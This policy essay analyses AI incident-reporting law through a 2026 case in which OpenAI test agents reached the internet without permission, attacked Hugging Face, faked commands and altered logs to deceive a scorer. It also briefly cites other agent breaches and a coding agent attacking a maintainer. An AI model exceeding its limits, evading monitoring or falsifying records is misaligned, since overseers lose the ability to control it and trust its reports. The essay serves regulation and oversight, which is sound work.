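METR and Redwood took no payment for the investigation, but they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much security damage was done or how good the company's own inquiry was. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew and when. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings in May and June. That account is quite candid, but a regulator with a duty to investigate would not have had to rely on the company to be open.

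#### Who was told, and when

Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and announced the incident on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about the company's own network on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it notified Hugging Face and published a first account (OpenAI, 2026). It also notified the EU's AI Office. In August the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed the company, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation both came out on 26 August.

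OpenAI's delay before 21 July was one day if counted from the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, ten days from the first code they ran there, 24 from the June alert and 56 from the first unauthorised internet access. A deadline that runs from discovery favours OpenAI if "the incident" means the attack on Hugging Face, but if it means agents escaping from a test, some of OpenAI's staff had discovered it in May.

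### The breach under European law

The breach doesn't fit any of the four results in Article 3(49) well. No one died or fell ill. A court might accept that Hugging Face is critical digital infrastructure, but the disruption would also have to be serious and irreversible, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

It is less clear whether the breach infringed fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. OpenAI says that the agents obtained "limited private data". If that included Europeans' personal details, the breach might count, but the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents focuses on large-scale infringements. For property, Taylor Wessing reports that the draft guidance considers how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. Copying a code repository leaves the original intact, and a company can replace stolen credentials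 within hours. Hugging Face could argue that it permanently lost the secrecy of its code. That argument would have some basis in the text of California's SB 53, which defines property to include intangible property, but the AI Act has no such definition.

Even this guidance applies only by analogy, because the Commission wrote it for high-risk systems under Article 73, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes it that way. For general-purpose models, the Commission has said elsewhere that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. On that reading the breach clearly qualifies, and under the Code OpenAI would have had to report it by 25 July, five days after learning that its models were involved. But Fischer and Presta point out that the Commission's statement is not binding, and a company that had not signed the Code could insist on the Act's own list.

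The AI Act mainly regulates products that companies place on the market, but the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Constantin warns that the reporting rules may therefore not cover it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, replies that models kept in-house may still fall under the Act. OpenAI's case does not depend entirely on this question, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

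Commentators disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the breach. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Fischer and Presta think that the definition arguably does not cover the breach, but the article they link to in support, from the law and security journal Lawfare, concludes the opposite. Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

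The case for a duty to report is stronger than the case against it for a company in OpenAI's position, because OpenAI signed a code that specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches and one of its own products was involved. The case would be much weaker for a company that had not signed the code and whose products were not involved.

#### The AI Office's inquiry

Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

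If the Act did not require a report, a fine for filing a poor one would be hard to defend in court. The Commission can continue its inquiry either way, because it has other powers to demand documents from developers. But to find that OpenAI broke Article 55, it would have to decide what counts as a serious incident. Such a finding would also give other companies a real case to compare with their own.

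A second OpenAI incident shows why they might want one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with OpenAI. The headline presents this as a failure to follow EU rules, but the article says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI thus formally reported one breach but not another, and an outsider cannot tell from the Act whether either decision was correct.

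### The breach under California law

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

He was plainly right about three of the four kinds of incident. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, since they were doing things it had tried to prevent and did not know about, but the statute still required death or injury.

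The clause on catastrophic risk covers, among other conduct, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the agents did both. But a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has presumably "materialised" only when harm of roughly that size happens, and the effect on four code repositories was far smaller.

#### Deception of the developer

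Of the four kinds of incident, the remaining one is the only kind that a developer may have to report before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, subject to the two qualifications about evaluations and catastrophic risk. Given METR's findings, this clause may apply to the breach.

Agents faked commands and altered logs, which are clearly deceptive techniques. It is less clear that they used them "against the frontier developer", because the main target was an automatic scorer and the investigators rarely found an intention to mislead humans. But OpenAI ran the scorer to learn what its models could do, so deceiving it could count as deceiving OpenAI, just as a taxpayer who lies on a form deceives the tax office even if only a computer reads it. The agents' failure to alter the transcripts themselves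 also should not matter, because the clause concerns what a model does "to subvert" monitoring, which can include an unsuccessful attempt.

OpenAI might object that all this happened in an evaluation, but the statute excludes deception only where the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on target software, not to test whether agents would forge their own records. Mission Local describes the reporting rules as covering incidents outside of an evaluation, which makes the exclusion sound broader than it is. If any test were enough for the exclusion, a developer could avoid the clause by calling most of its internal work testing.

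The hardest condition to satisfy is the last, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because some 700 agents attacked a company unrelated to their task, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Damage of $1 billion is also plausible for a cyberattack, since the NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage by a common estimate.

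However, these facts show that the attack was dangerous, while the clause depends on whether the deception was dangerous. The faked commands were simple trials that an attentive reader would notice. A regulator would therefore have to argue that agents which coordinate an intrusion and also practise falsifying their records are more dangerous than agents which do only one of these. I think a court could easily accept this argument, but its lawyer could just as easily advise a company that it need not report.

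The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI knew of the break-in on 20 July, but someone had to read the transcripts to find the falsified records, so the deadline under this clause might have fallen weeks after the attack became public.

SB 53 handles unreleased models better than the AI Act. It covers frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident arose from internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models. The public may report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on 16 July, although it could not yet have named the model.

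The law's narrow scope was a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, says it was a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links this change to alarm over rogue AI.

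### Faster clocks and a different kind of trigger

New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives 15 days. The shorter deadline would have made no difference for the Hugging Face breach, because the breach fell outside the definition of a reportable incident and no deadline applied. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' shared threshold.

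Reporting speed would have mattered a great deal if the law had covered agents moving through a network without permission and the clock had started with the alert of 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents ran code at Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, while they were spreading through its servers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends a change in this direction, requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use.

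China's measures do not apply to a breach between two companies outside China, but they would apply if a Chinese laboratory's AI agents attacked a Chinese platform. The platform would have to report first, within four hours, even if it did not know who the intruder was. The laboratory would have to report separately on the damage to its own network. Whether either incident reached the grade that requires a report might depend on its cost, and cleaning up 41 servers and replacing every exposed credential could plausibly cost 5 million yuan.

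A rule of this kind would catch the break-in more reliably than the American laws do, but it might still miss what was new about it. The authority would receive a report about stolen credentials and affected servers that need not mention that agents had been cooperating against instructions for two months. A cybersecurity team can fix a server vulnerability without learning anything about the model that found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company itself initially understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models pursuing hard tasks by means that it did not want.

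### Medicare and Gemini

In two other breaches, the companies decided for themselves when to disclose and waited weeks. An OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by emailing an inbox for general public enquiries. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

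OpenAI's delay in telling the victim was more serious than Google's delay in telling the public, because the owner of a compromised system may need to fix a vulnerability or warn its users. None of the laws in the table would have required Google to tell the public, since they all direct reports to an authority, and California exempts those reports from its public records law. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without telling the public about an incident.

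OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Companies understandably want to investigate first, because an early report may be wrong and is hard to take back. The EU's rules for high-risk systems sensibly allow an incomplete report, and SB 53 lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. Neither provision would have helped Australia, because OpenAI had no deadline for telling it anything.

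OpenAI notified Hugging Face one day after making the connection, sooner than it notified Australia. Publicity may partly explain the difference. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI could not expect the matter to stay private. The owners of the Medicare portal had made no such announcement. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but GovAI's survey of recent incidents suggests a similar one. The public learned of those incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the AI firms themselves, although several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting.

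California requires a developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier model, so Google would still have to report one that occurred while an outside laboratory was testing Gemini. But Google's 15 days to report would begin only when it discovered the incident. Unless its contract required the laboratory to tell Google, the laboratory could wait months to do so without either of them missing a deadline.

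Companies are also unlikely to be prosecuted under hacking law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta conclude that there is no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. A prosecutor would have to show that a person at the company meant the break-in to happen, and the evidence suggests that people at OpenAI did not know about it.

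### The federal response of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout. The government has tried to fill this gap without legislation. In September several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits. In October the White House AI task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents, and NIST, NSA and CISA then issued voluntary guidance on "control incidents".

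The agencies' definition would easily have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had asked its models to attack a particular piece of software and they attacked another company instead. The falsified records could also count as undermining human oversight, and nobody would have to show that they increased the risk of a catastrophe. The exclusion for events that an outsider causes would not apply. Some agents acted on other agents' messages, including one that had hesitated until it received a "GO", but those messages came from inside OpenAI's own tests.

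More importantly, the definition could have applied before the attack. An agent that reaches the internet when its operator has forbidden it to has arguably already overstepped a serious limit, so the first control incident would have been on 26 May. OpenAI would still have had to recognise it as one. Its staff saw the behaviour in May and again in June and let the work continue both times, so a definition would have helped only if it had also changed their response.

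The task force's demand for immediate disclosure, as worded, is stricter than any state deadline. Taken literally, it would have barred OpenAI from spending a month investigating the Medicare breach before contacting Australia. But "immediately" needs a starting point, and without an agreed definition of an incident, a company that waited three weeks could say it had only just understood what happened.

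The agencies' practices could supply the missing definition if the government made them binding. Officials would then have to decide who reports in cases like Gemini's. The agencies judge an agent's conduct by the limits its operator set. In Gemini's case, the operator was arguably the outside laboratory, but only Google could retrain the model. The simplest answer is to require both to report. The laboratory knows what the agent was told to do, which is necessary for judging whether it overstepped.

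## Thresholds that trigger before harm and across borders

The Hugging Face breach fell outside California's reporting law mainly because nobody was hurt. Lawmakers could close that gap with a pre-harm trigger, a threshold that requires certain types of event to be reported even without confirmed damage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue for such triggers and propose rules for escalating incidents to other states or an international body. They tested their rules on ten incidents, with mixed results.

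### The argument and its premises

Gomez and colleagues would have three types of event escalated at once:

- A model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- Someone takes the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its own system.

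Their argument has three premises: there is little time to intervene, inaction is likely to lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. If all three hold, a company that waits for confirmed harm will report too late or never.

The premise about time is plausible for stolen weights, because a thief can copy the file within minutes and nobody can then be sure of recovering every copy. But the time can be too short for a report to help. The NotPetya malware hit many networks almost simultaneously, so a notice to a ministry would have arrived after the damage. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, intruders had access for about fourteen months and reached roughly 18,000 organisations. There was enough time for a report, but nobody had noticed the intrusion. Pre-harm triggers help most when someone has noticed the event and others still have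 days or weeks to protect themselves. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

The weakest premise is that severe harm is likely. Nobody knows how often a model's advice on pathogens leads to an attack, and most people who receive such advice probably never try to use it. But even a low probability of harm can justify a duty to report, because a report is cheap. Suppose that a report costs $50,000 in staff time, that the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to $1 billion of damage, and that a warning would remove a tenth of that risk. The expected saving is $100,000, twice the cost of the report. The same calculation wouldn't justify a drastic response, such as shutting down a service that earns millions of dollars a day.

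The third premise is well supported. If a chatbot helps someone make a toxin, the developer may have a record of the conversation, while the hospital treating the victims does not know that a chatbot was involved. Gomez and Machado conclude in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that rules requiring confirmed harm will catch such cases only after the damage has spread. Developers also have the least reason to volunteer what they see, which is an argument for mandatory reporting. However, the developer of an open-weight model may not see the conversation either. A reporting duty on developers also would not have exposed the state-run influence campaigns that intelligence agencies and journalists found, because those campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems.

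### Models from other fields

#### Diseases that states must always report

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. Officials don't first assess how serious the case is. For other events, they assess whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, even if the cause is unconfirmed.

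This combination of a short list and a general test would suit AI well. The list allows quick decisions in the worst cases, and the test can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. But loss of control has no equivalent of the laboratory test that identifies smallpox. Of the three AI triggers, theft of weights is the most like a listed disease, because whether a copy left the company is a factual question, even if investigators need time to answer it.

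#### Numbers and groups of incidents in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. Firms classify an incident by the number of clients affected, its duration, its geographical spread, the data lost, the importance of the service and the cost. The thresholds for a "major" incident include effects on more than 10% of clients or more than 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries and a cost of more than €100,000.

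Under DORA, firms also check every month for incidents from the past six months that share an apparent root cause, and count them together. Suppose one faulty update makes a large bank's payment service fail three times in four months. Each failure affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000, which is below both thresholds. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank must treat them as a major incident.

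These thresholds still require an actual disruption, though a far smaller one than the $1 billion in California's law. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services, also covers incidents that *could* cause severe disruption. It requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month, so a company can warn others before it fully understands what happened.

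#### Investigation without blame in aviation

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation requires investigators to examine serious near misses as well as accidents. The investigations aim only to prevent a recurrence, not to establish blame or liability. A pilot who descended to the wrong altitude can therefore explain why, and the airline can change a confusing procedure before two aircraft collide.

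Nuclear power has a useful rule about borders. Under a convention adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, a country must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, however mild it is at home. The seven-level scale of nuclear events informs the public and doesn't determine whether a country must notify the agency.

These fields had decades to develop their measurements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a discussion that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, warns against relying on the analogy, since both industries work with precise probabilities. AI developers can't yet calculate the chance that an agent will escape the way a nuclear engineer calculates the chance that a pump will fail, so they can copy these fields' procedures more easily than their numbers.

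### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues started from 27 possible considerations, drawn from these fields and from AI law, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through them in order:

1. **AI causation.** Was an AI system a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. **Scope.** Do existing rules exclude the field, as the EU's AI Act excludes military uses?
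3. **Immediate escalation.** Did the incident involve CBRN help, stolen weights or a developer without control? If so, the assessor escalates it without waiting for harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar kind of deployment and 90 for a behaviour that appears in several models.
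5. **Harm.** Is there harm of a recognised kind, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread across borders.** Do states need to work together to contain the incident or respond to its spread?
7. **Irreversible harm with effects abroad.** Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others, even if the incident itself has stopped spreading?
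8. **Near miss.** Did something narrowly prevent severe harm, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means states need to coordinate a response; "alert", which means they should share information or offer help; and "discard", which means no international response is necessary. A discarded incident may still need domestic attention.

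#### Measuring what cannot be undone

To judge irreversibility, the assessor asks in turn whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and restore the society around it. At each stage, they estimate *D*, the share of the earlier state that is permanently lost, from 0 (fully recoverable) to 1 (nothing recoverable). If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for every later stage.

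The study's companion paper calculates total damage as *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per victim, *N* is the number of victims and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. If a corrupted model costs 50,000 small firms €200 each, 30% of the loss is permanent (*D* = 0.3) and reaching a new normal costs €1 million, the total is €3 million plus €1 million, or €4 million. If all of the loss were permanent, the total would be €11 million.

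Nobody will know *D* on the first day, so assessors use the worst value consistent with the first report and lower it later. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open is worthwhile when damage may be permanent and its extent is uncertain. A cautious first estimate is sensible, but the worst case will look worse when less is known about an incident, so assessors could escalate the incidents they understand least rather than the most dangerous ones.

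#### The ten incidents

The researchers chose incidents to cover the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice, along with some newer ones. They asked whether their criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step and on what evidence, and then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

| Incident | Result | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
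| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors | Escalate | Judged as a group of incidents |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed, with 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss with limited actual harm |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Judged as a group of incidents |
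| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
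| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that spread AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A network of over 280 websites seeded AI training data with Russian disinformation | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no international response. The criteria worked best for single severe events with a clear start and a clear link to AI. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small events, for near misses, and for psychological harm, which the severity scale describes poorly.

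#### Why existing rules miss incidents

From these cases, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents. The most direct is requiring confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier, as the American and European rules on serious incidents do.

A threshold that judges each incident by itself can miss harm that adds up across many incidents. Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak. The researchers put a single image at level 2 or 3 on the scale, but millions of them at level 4 or 5. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no rule like DORA's for adding incidents up.

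A threshold may also be impossible to test in practice. An engineer with a day to decide whether an event infringed a fundamental right can't find the answer in a log. Exact numbers avoid this problem but can exclude serious harms. For example, a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would reach neither of California's figures for a catastrophe.

The remaining pattern is to look for a distinct event when the harm is continuous, such as a chatbot's gradual effect on its users' mental health. For such harm, the researchers would require a report when its rate changes abnormally, much as banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set limit.

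### What a test by the designers can show

An exercise of this kind can reveal a gap in a rule with one convincing example. Regardless of who carries out the exercise, the Grok case shows that a very large harm can fall outside a law that has no grouping rule.

The exercise can't show how many dangerous incidents the criteria would catch in use, or how many false alarms they would raise. The designers chose and judged the ten cases themselves, knowing how each had turned out. Nearly all the cases were already notorious, and they included none of the thousands of routine events that a real office would have to sort through. The designers acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might decide differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. A better test would include harmless events and give independent teams only the facts available on the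 first day.

The published results suggest that the teams would disagree. The Grok and ChatGPT cases passed the severity test, which requires level 4 in at least one category of harm, although the researchers report that neither reached level 4 in any category. Both would probably have escalated anyway, because people in more than one country suffered harm. Nobody knew who ran the coding agent, so nobody could confirm that its developer was able to stop it. That seems to meet the condition for immediate escalation, but the case led only to an alert.

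The ricin case is more troubling. The immediate trigger is meant to cover help with such a weapon, but assessors consider AI causation first, and the case failed that test. It would have been better to keep the case open, as the criteria also require when the evidence on causation is weak. In a real plot, the police might need weeks to search a suspect's chat history.

Criterion 6, by contrast, could trigger escalation too easily. Under the detailed instructions, confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough, however minor. A travel app that booked the wrong dates for customers in France and Spain would therefore need a coordinated international response. Adding a minimum level of harm would easily fix this.

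The Hugging Face breach, which came after the study's cut-off of April 2026, exposes a problem with the trigger for lost control. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the test while the agents were attacking, but it didn't know that it needed to. Once it knew, it could act, so there may have been no moment when the company had lost control and knew it. A lawyer could therefore argue that the duty to report never arose. A clearer trigger would cover any period in which a system acted outside its developer's control, even if the developer discovered this only afterwards.

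### An invented year of reports

The choice between thresholds depends partly on numbers, as this invented example shows. In one year, a country's AI developers record 1,030 unusual events, 30 of them dangerous, meaning they will lead to serious harm unless somebody acts. Developers learn of the resulting harm in only six cases, after it has happened, because the rest happens elsewhere and nobody traces it back to them.

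Under a confirmed-harm threshold, developers report the six dangerous events with known harm and two others in which AI turns out not to have caused the harm. Under a pre-harm threshold, they report any event whose type is on a short list. The list covers 24 of the 30 dangerous events, including four of the six with known harm, but also 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones.

| Threshold | Reports filed | Dangerous events caught | Caught before harm | False alarms |
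|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed harm | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Pre-harm | 74 | 24 | 24 | 50 |
| Either | 78 | 26 | 24 | 52 |

The pre-harm threshold catches four times as many dangerous events as the confirmed-harm threshold, and catches them all early enough to act, but about two-thirds of its reports are false alarms. Adding the confirmed-harm threshold produces only four more reports and catches two dangerous events that the pre-harm threshold missed, so a sensible law would use both.

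The result depends heavily on how well lawmakers write the list. If vague wording brought in 200 harmless events instead of 50, only 24 of the 224 reports under the pre-harm threshold would concern a real danger. At two working days per report, two or three officials could still read them all, so a national regulator can handle many false alarms.

An international body can tolerate fewer false alarms than a national regulator can. If ten countries each passed on 74 unsorted reports a year, it would receive about 14 a week, most of them about harmless events, and ministers might soon start ignoring them. Some false alarms could also provoke accusations between governments. It would be better for national regulators to collect reports under a broad threshold and pass on only those that meet a narrower one, as health authorities do when they assess an outbreak before telling the WHO.

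### Independent investigation and shared lessons

Regulators learn from a report only that something happened. In the policy brief that recommended mandatory reports of near misses, GovAI also addresses what should follow a report, noting that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation of an incident, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

GovAI proposes mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. After the Hugging Face breach, an investigator with legal powers could have examined OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine. Lawmakers would still have to define "sufficiently serious", and if they defined it by the damage done, the rule would again exclude events that had not yet caused harm. The WHO's method, which lists events that always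 qualify and applies a general test to the rest, could also work here.

GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep. Such a rule might have preserved the message board that OpenAI erased in July. Developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and other companies would learn what went wrong. The brief recommends more reliable ways to identify which agent took an action, and trials of safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

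Caroline Jeanmarie, by contrast, would leave near misses to voluntary reporting. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends the same. It summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025, and not every participant supported the recommendation. Some feared that companies would write poor reports just to satisfy the law if reporting were compulsory. Others feared that companies would not disclose serious harm if reporting were voluntary.

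Both fears are reasonable, but they apply to different events. A company loses little by volunteering a minor mistake, and a candid account is more useful than a legally cautious one. It has much more to lose by admitting that someone stole its model weights, so a voluntary channel is least likely to bring in the most important reports. This favours mandatory reporting for a short list of events and voluntary reporting for everything else. The EU's Code of Practice provides neither for near misses. Signatories report these mainly as an addition to a serious incident report, and may do so up to 60 days after resolving that incident.

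### A 72-hour limit for the whole world

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, wants a similar duty in every country. It proposes mandatory reporting of serious AI safety incidents within about 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). The deadline would be part of a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. *The Essential Convergence* (Strategic Foresight Group, 2026) describes common minimum safeguards and leaves the rest of AI law to each state.

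*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article about the proposal on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, lists events that could count as critical incidents: stolen weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. Most of these events could count before they cause harm, but cyberattacks count only if they cause it. "Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad for an international rule because it would include an AI agent editing the wrong spreadsheet.

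The article argues that a 72-hour reporting deadline would match practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, and that those fields didn't wait for treaties. The comparison is loose because the WHO's limit is 24 hours, and the duties to tell other states about outbreaks and nuclear accidents rest on binding international agreements. Governments agree more on which risks to worry about than on when a company must report. The article cites California's duty to report stolen weights as evidence that governments are converging, but that duty applies only if someone is injured or killed.

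The think tank's more original point is that countries that buy AI rather than build it can set safety conditions for any system sold in their markets, through procurement rules, certification or insurance. Incident reporting could be one of those conditions, and a country could impose it without waiting for a treaty. Australia, for example, could require any AI company that sells to its government to report an intrusion into a public system within 72 hours. A small country would have less bargaining power unless it joined with others.

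### Who would receive an international report

No international body is responsible for receiving reports of dangerous AI events from around the world. The EU's AI Office receives them for the EU. The OECD's monitor collects news articles and takes one to four days to process an event, so it can't serve as an alarm. If a chatbot's advice led to an outbreak, the WHO would hear about it as a disease rather than an AI event, perhaps long after the conversation.

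The Strategic Foresight Group proposes an International AI Incident Reporting Exchange to fill this gap. According to Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026), it would cover near misses, safety failures, newly found vulnerabilities and the results of tests in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, asked for something more modest at the launch in Geneva in July. ICT4Peace quotes him as saying countries could agree on "maintaining a register of dangerous incidents". A register would help researchers find patterns, but someone must also be available at any hour to respond to urgent reports.

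An existing body might take on that work. Government AI safety institutes already belong to an international network and have the technical skill, but most were designed to advise and can't compel a company to act. Chatham House suggests that UN offices keep ready-made tools for particular kinds of AI crisis, so that states needn't wait for a comprehensive treaty. Mengesha (2026) explains that so little of this exists because the few who pay for preparation bear the whole cost of something that benefits everyone, which leads them to spend too little. He proposes that companies and governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs.

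#### Would anyone share the sensitive facts?

The objection that companies and states won't tell a foreign body about their own weaknesses is too strong for companies. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which competitors including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they share, and the agreement doesn't create a reporting duty. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a designated authority, and the companies' agreement is an example of the former.

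The Future Society recommends trusted intermediaries that remove names before passing on what they learn, and protection from competition law for companies that share safety information. Removing names works in aviation, where there are many airlines. It would work less well for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies could lose control of a thousand agents at once, so rivals could probably guess which one had.

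States have stronger reasons to stay silent. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code is a hard case for any international body, because it meets the criteria for escalation and the suspected culprit is a state, China. If China were a member, American officials would be unlikely to tell the body what they knew about the hackers' methods. The same would be true if they suspected a foreign government of stealing a model's weights.

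If an agent escapes by accident and starts copying itself to servers abroad, the state where it began needs other states to find and remove the copies. It can tell them what to look for without revealing how the model works. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that states set up technical channels in advance, for officials to use before anyone publicly assigns blame. Even the main rivals, the US and China, have shown some interest in cooperating. GCSP reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists.

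An international duty to report should therefore start with accidents and leave espionage to allies and existing intelligence channels. A government could still hide an embarrassing accident. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union could not stay silent for long because monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. An escaped AI agent may also leave traces on foreign computers, but these may look like the work of an ordinary hacker, and other states would have to know what to look for.

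## What a red line is and when it is precise enough to apply

A ban needs more careful wording than a reporting rule. Türk, the UN human rights chief, left governments to word his red lines, which is most of the work of setting them.

### Red lines, thresholds, standards and moratoriums

Red lines are bans that no benefit may outweigh, but people often use the term for weaker rules. Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model can explain how to make a nerve agent. Under a risk threshold, the laboratory would estimate how likely the model is to cause deaths and add safeguards if the estimate exceeded a limit set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds as points above which extra precautions become necessary.

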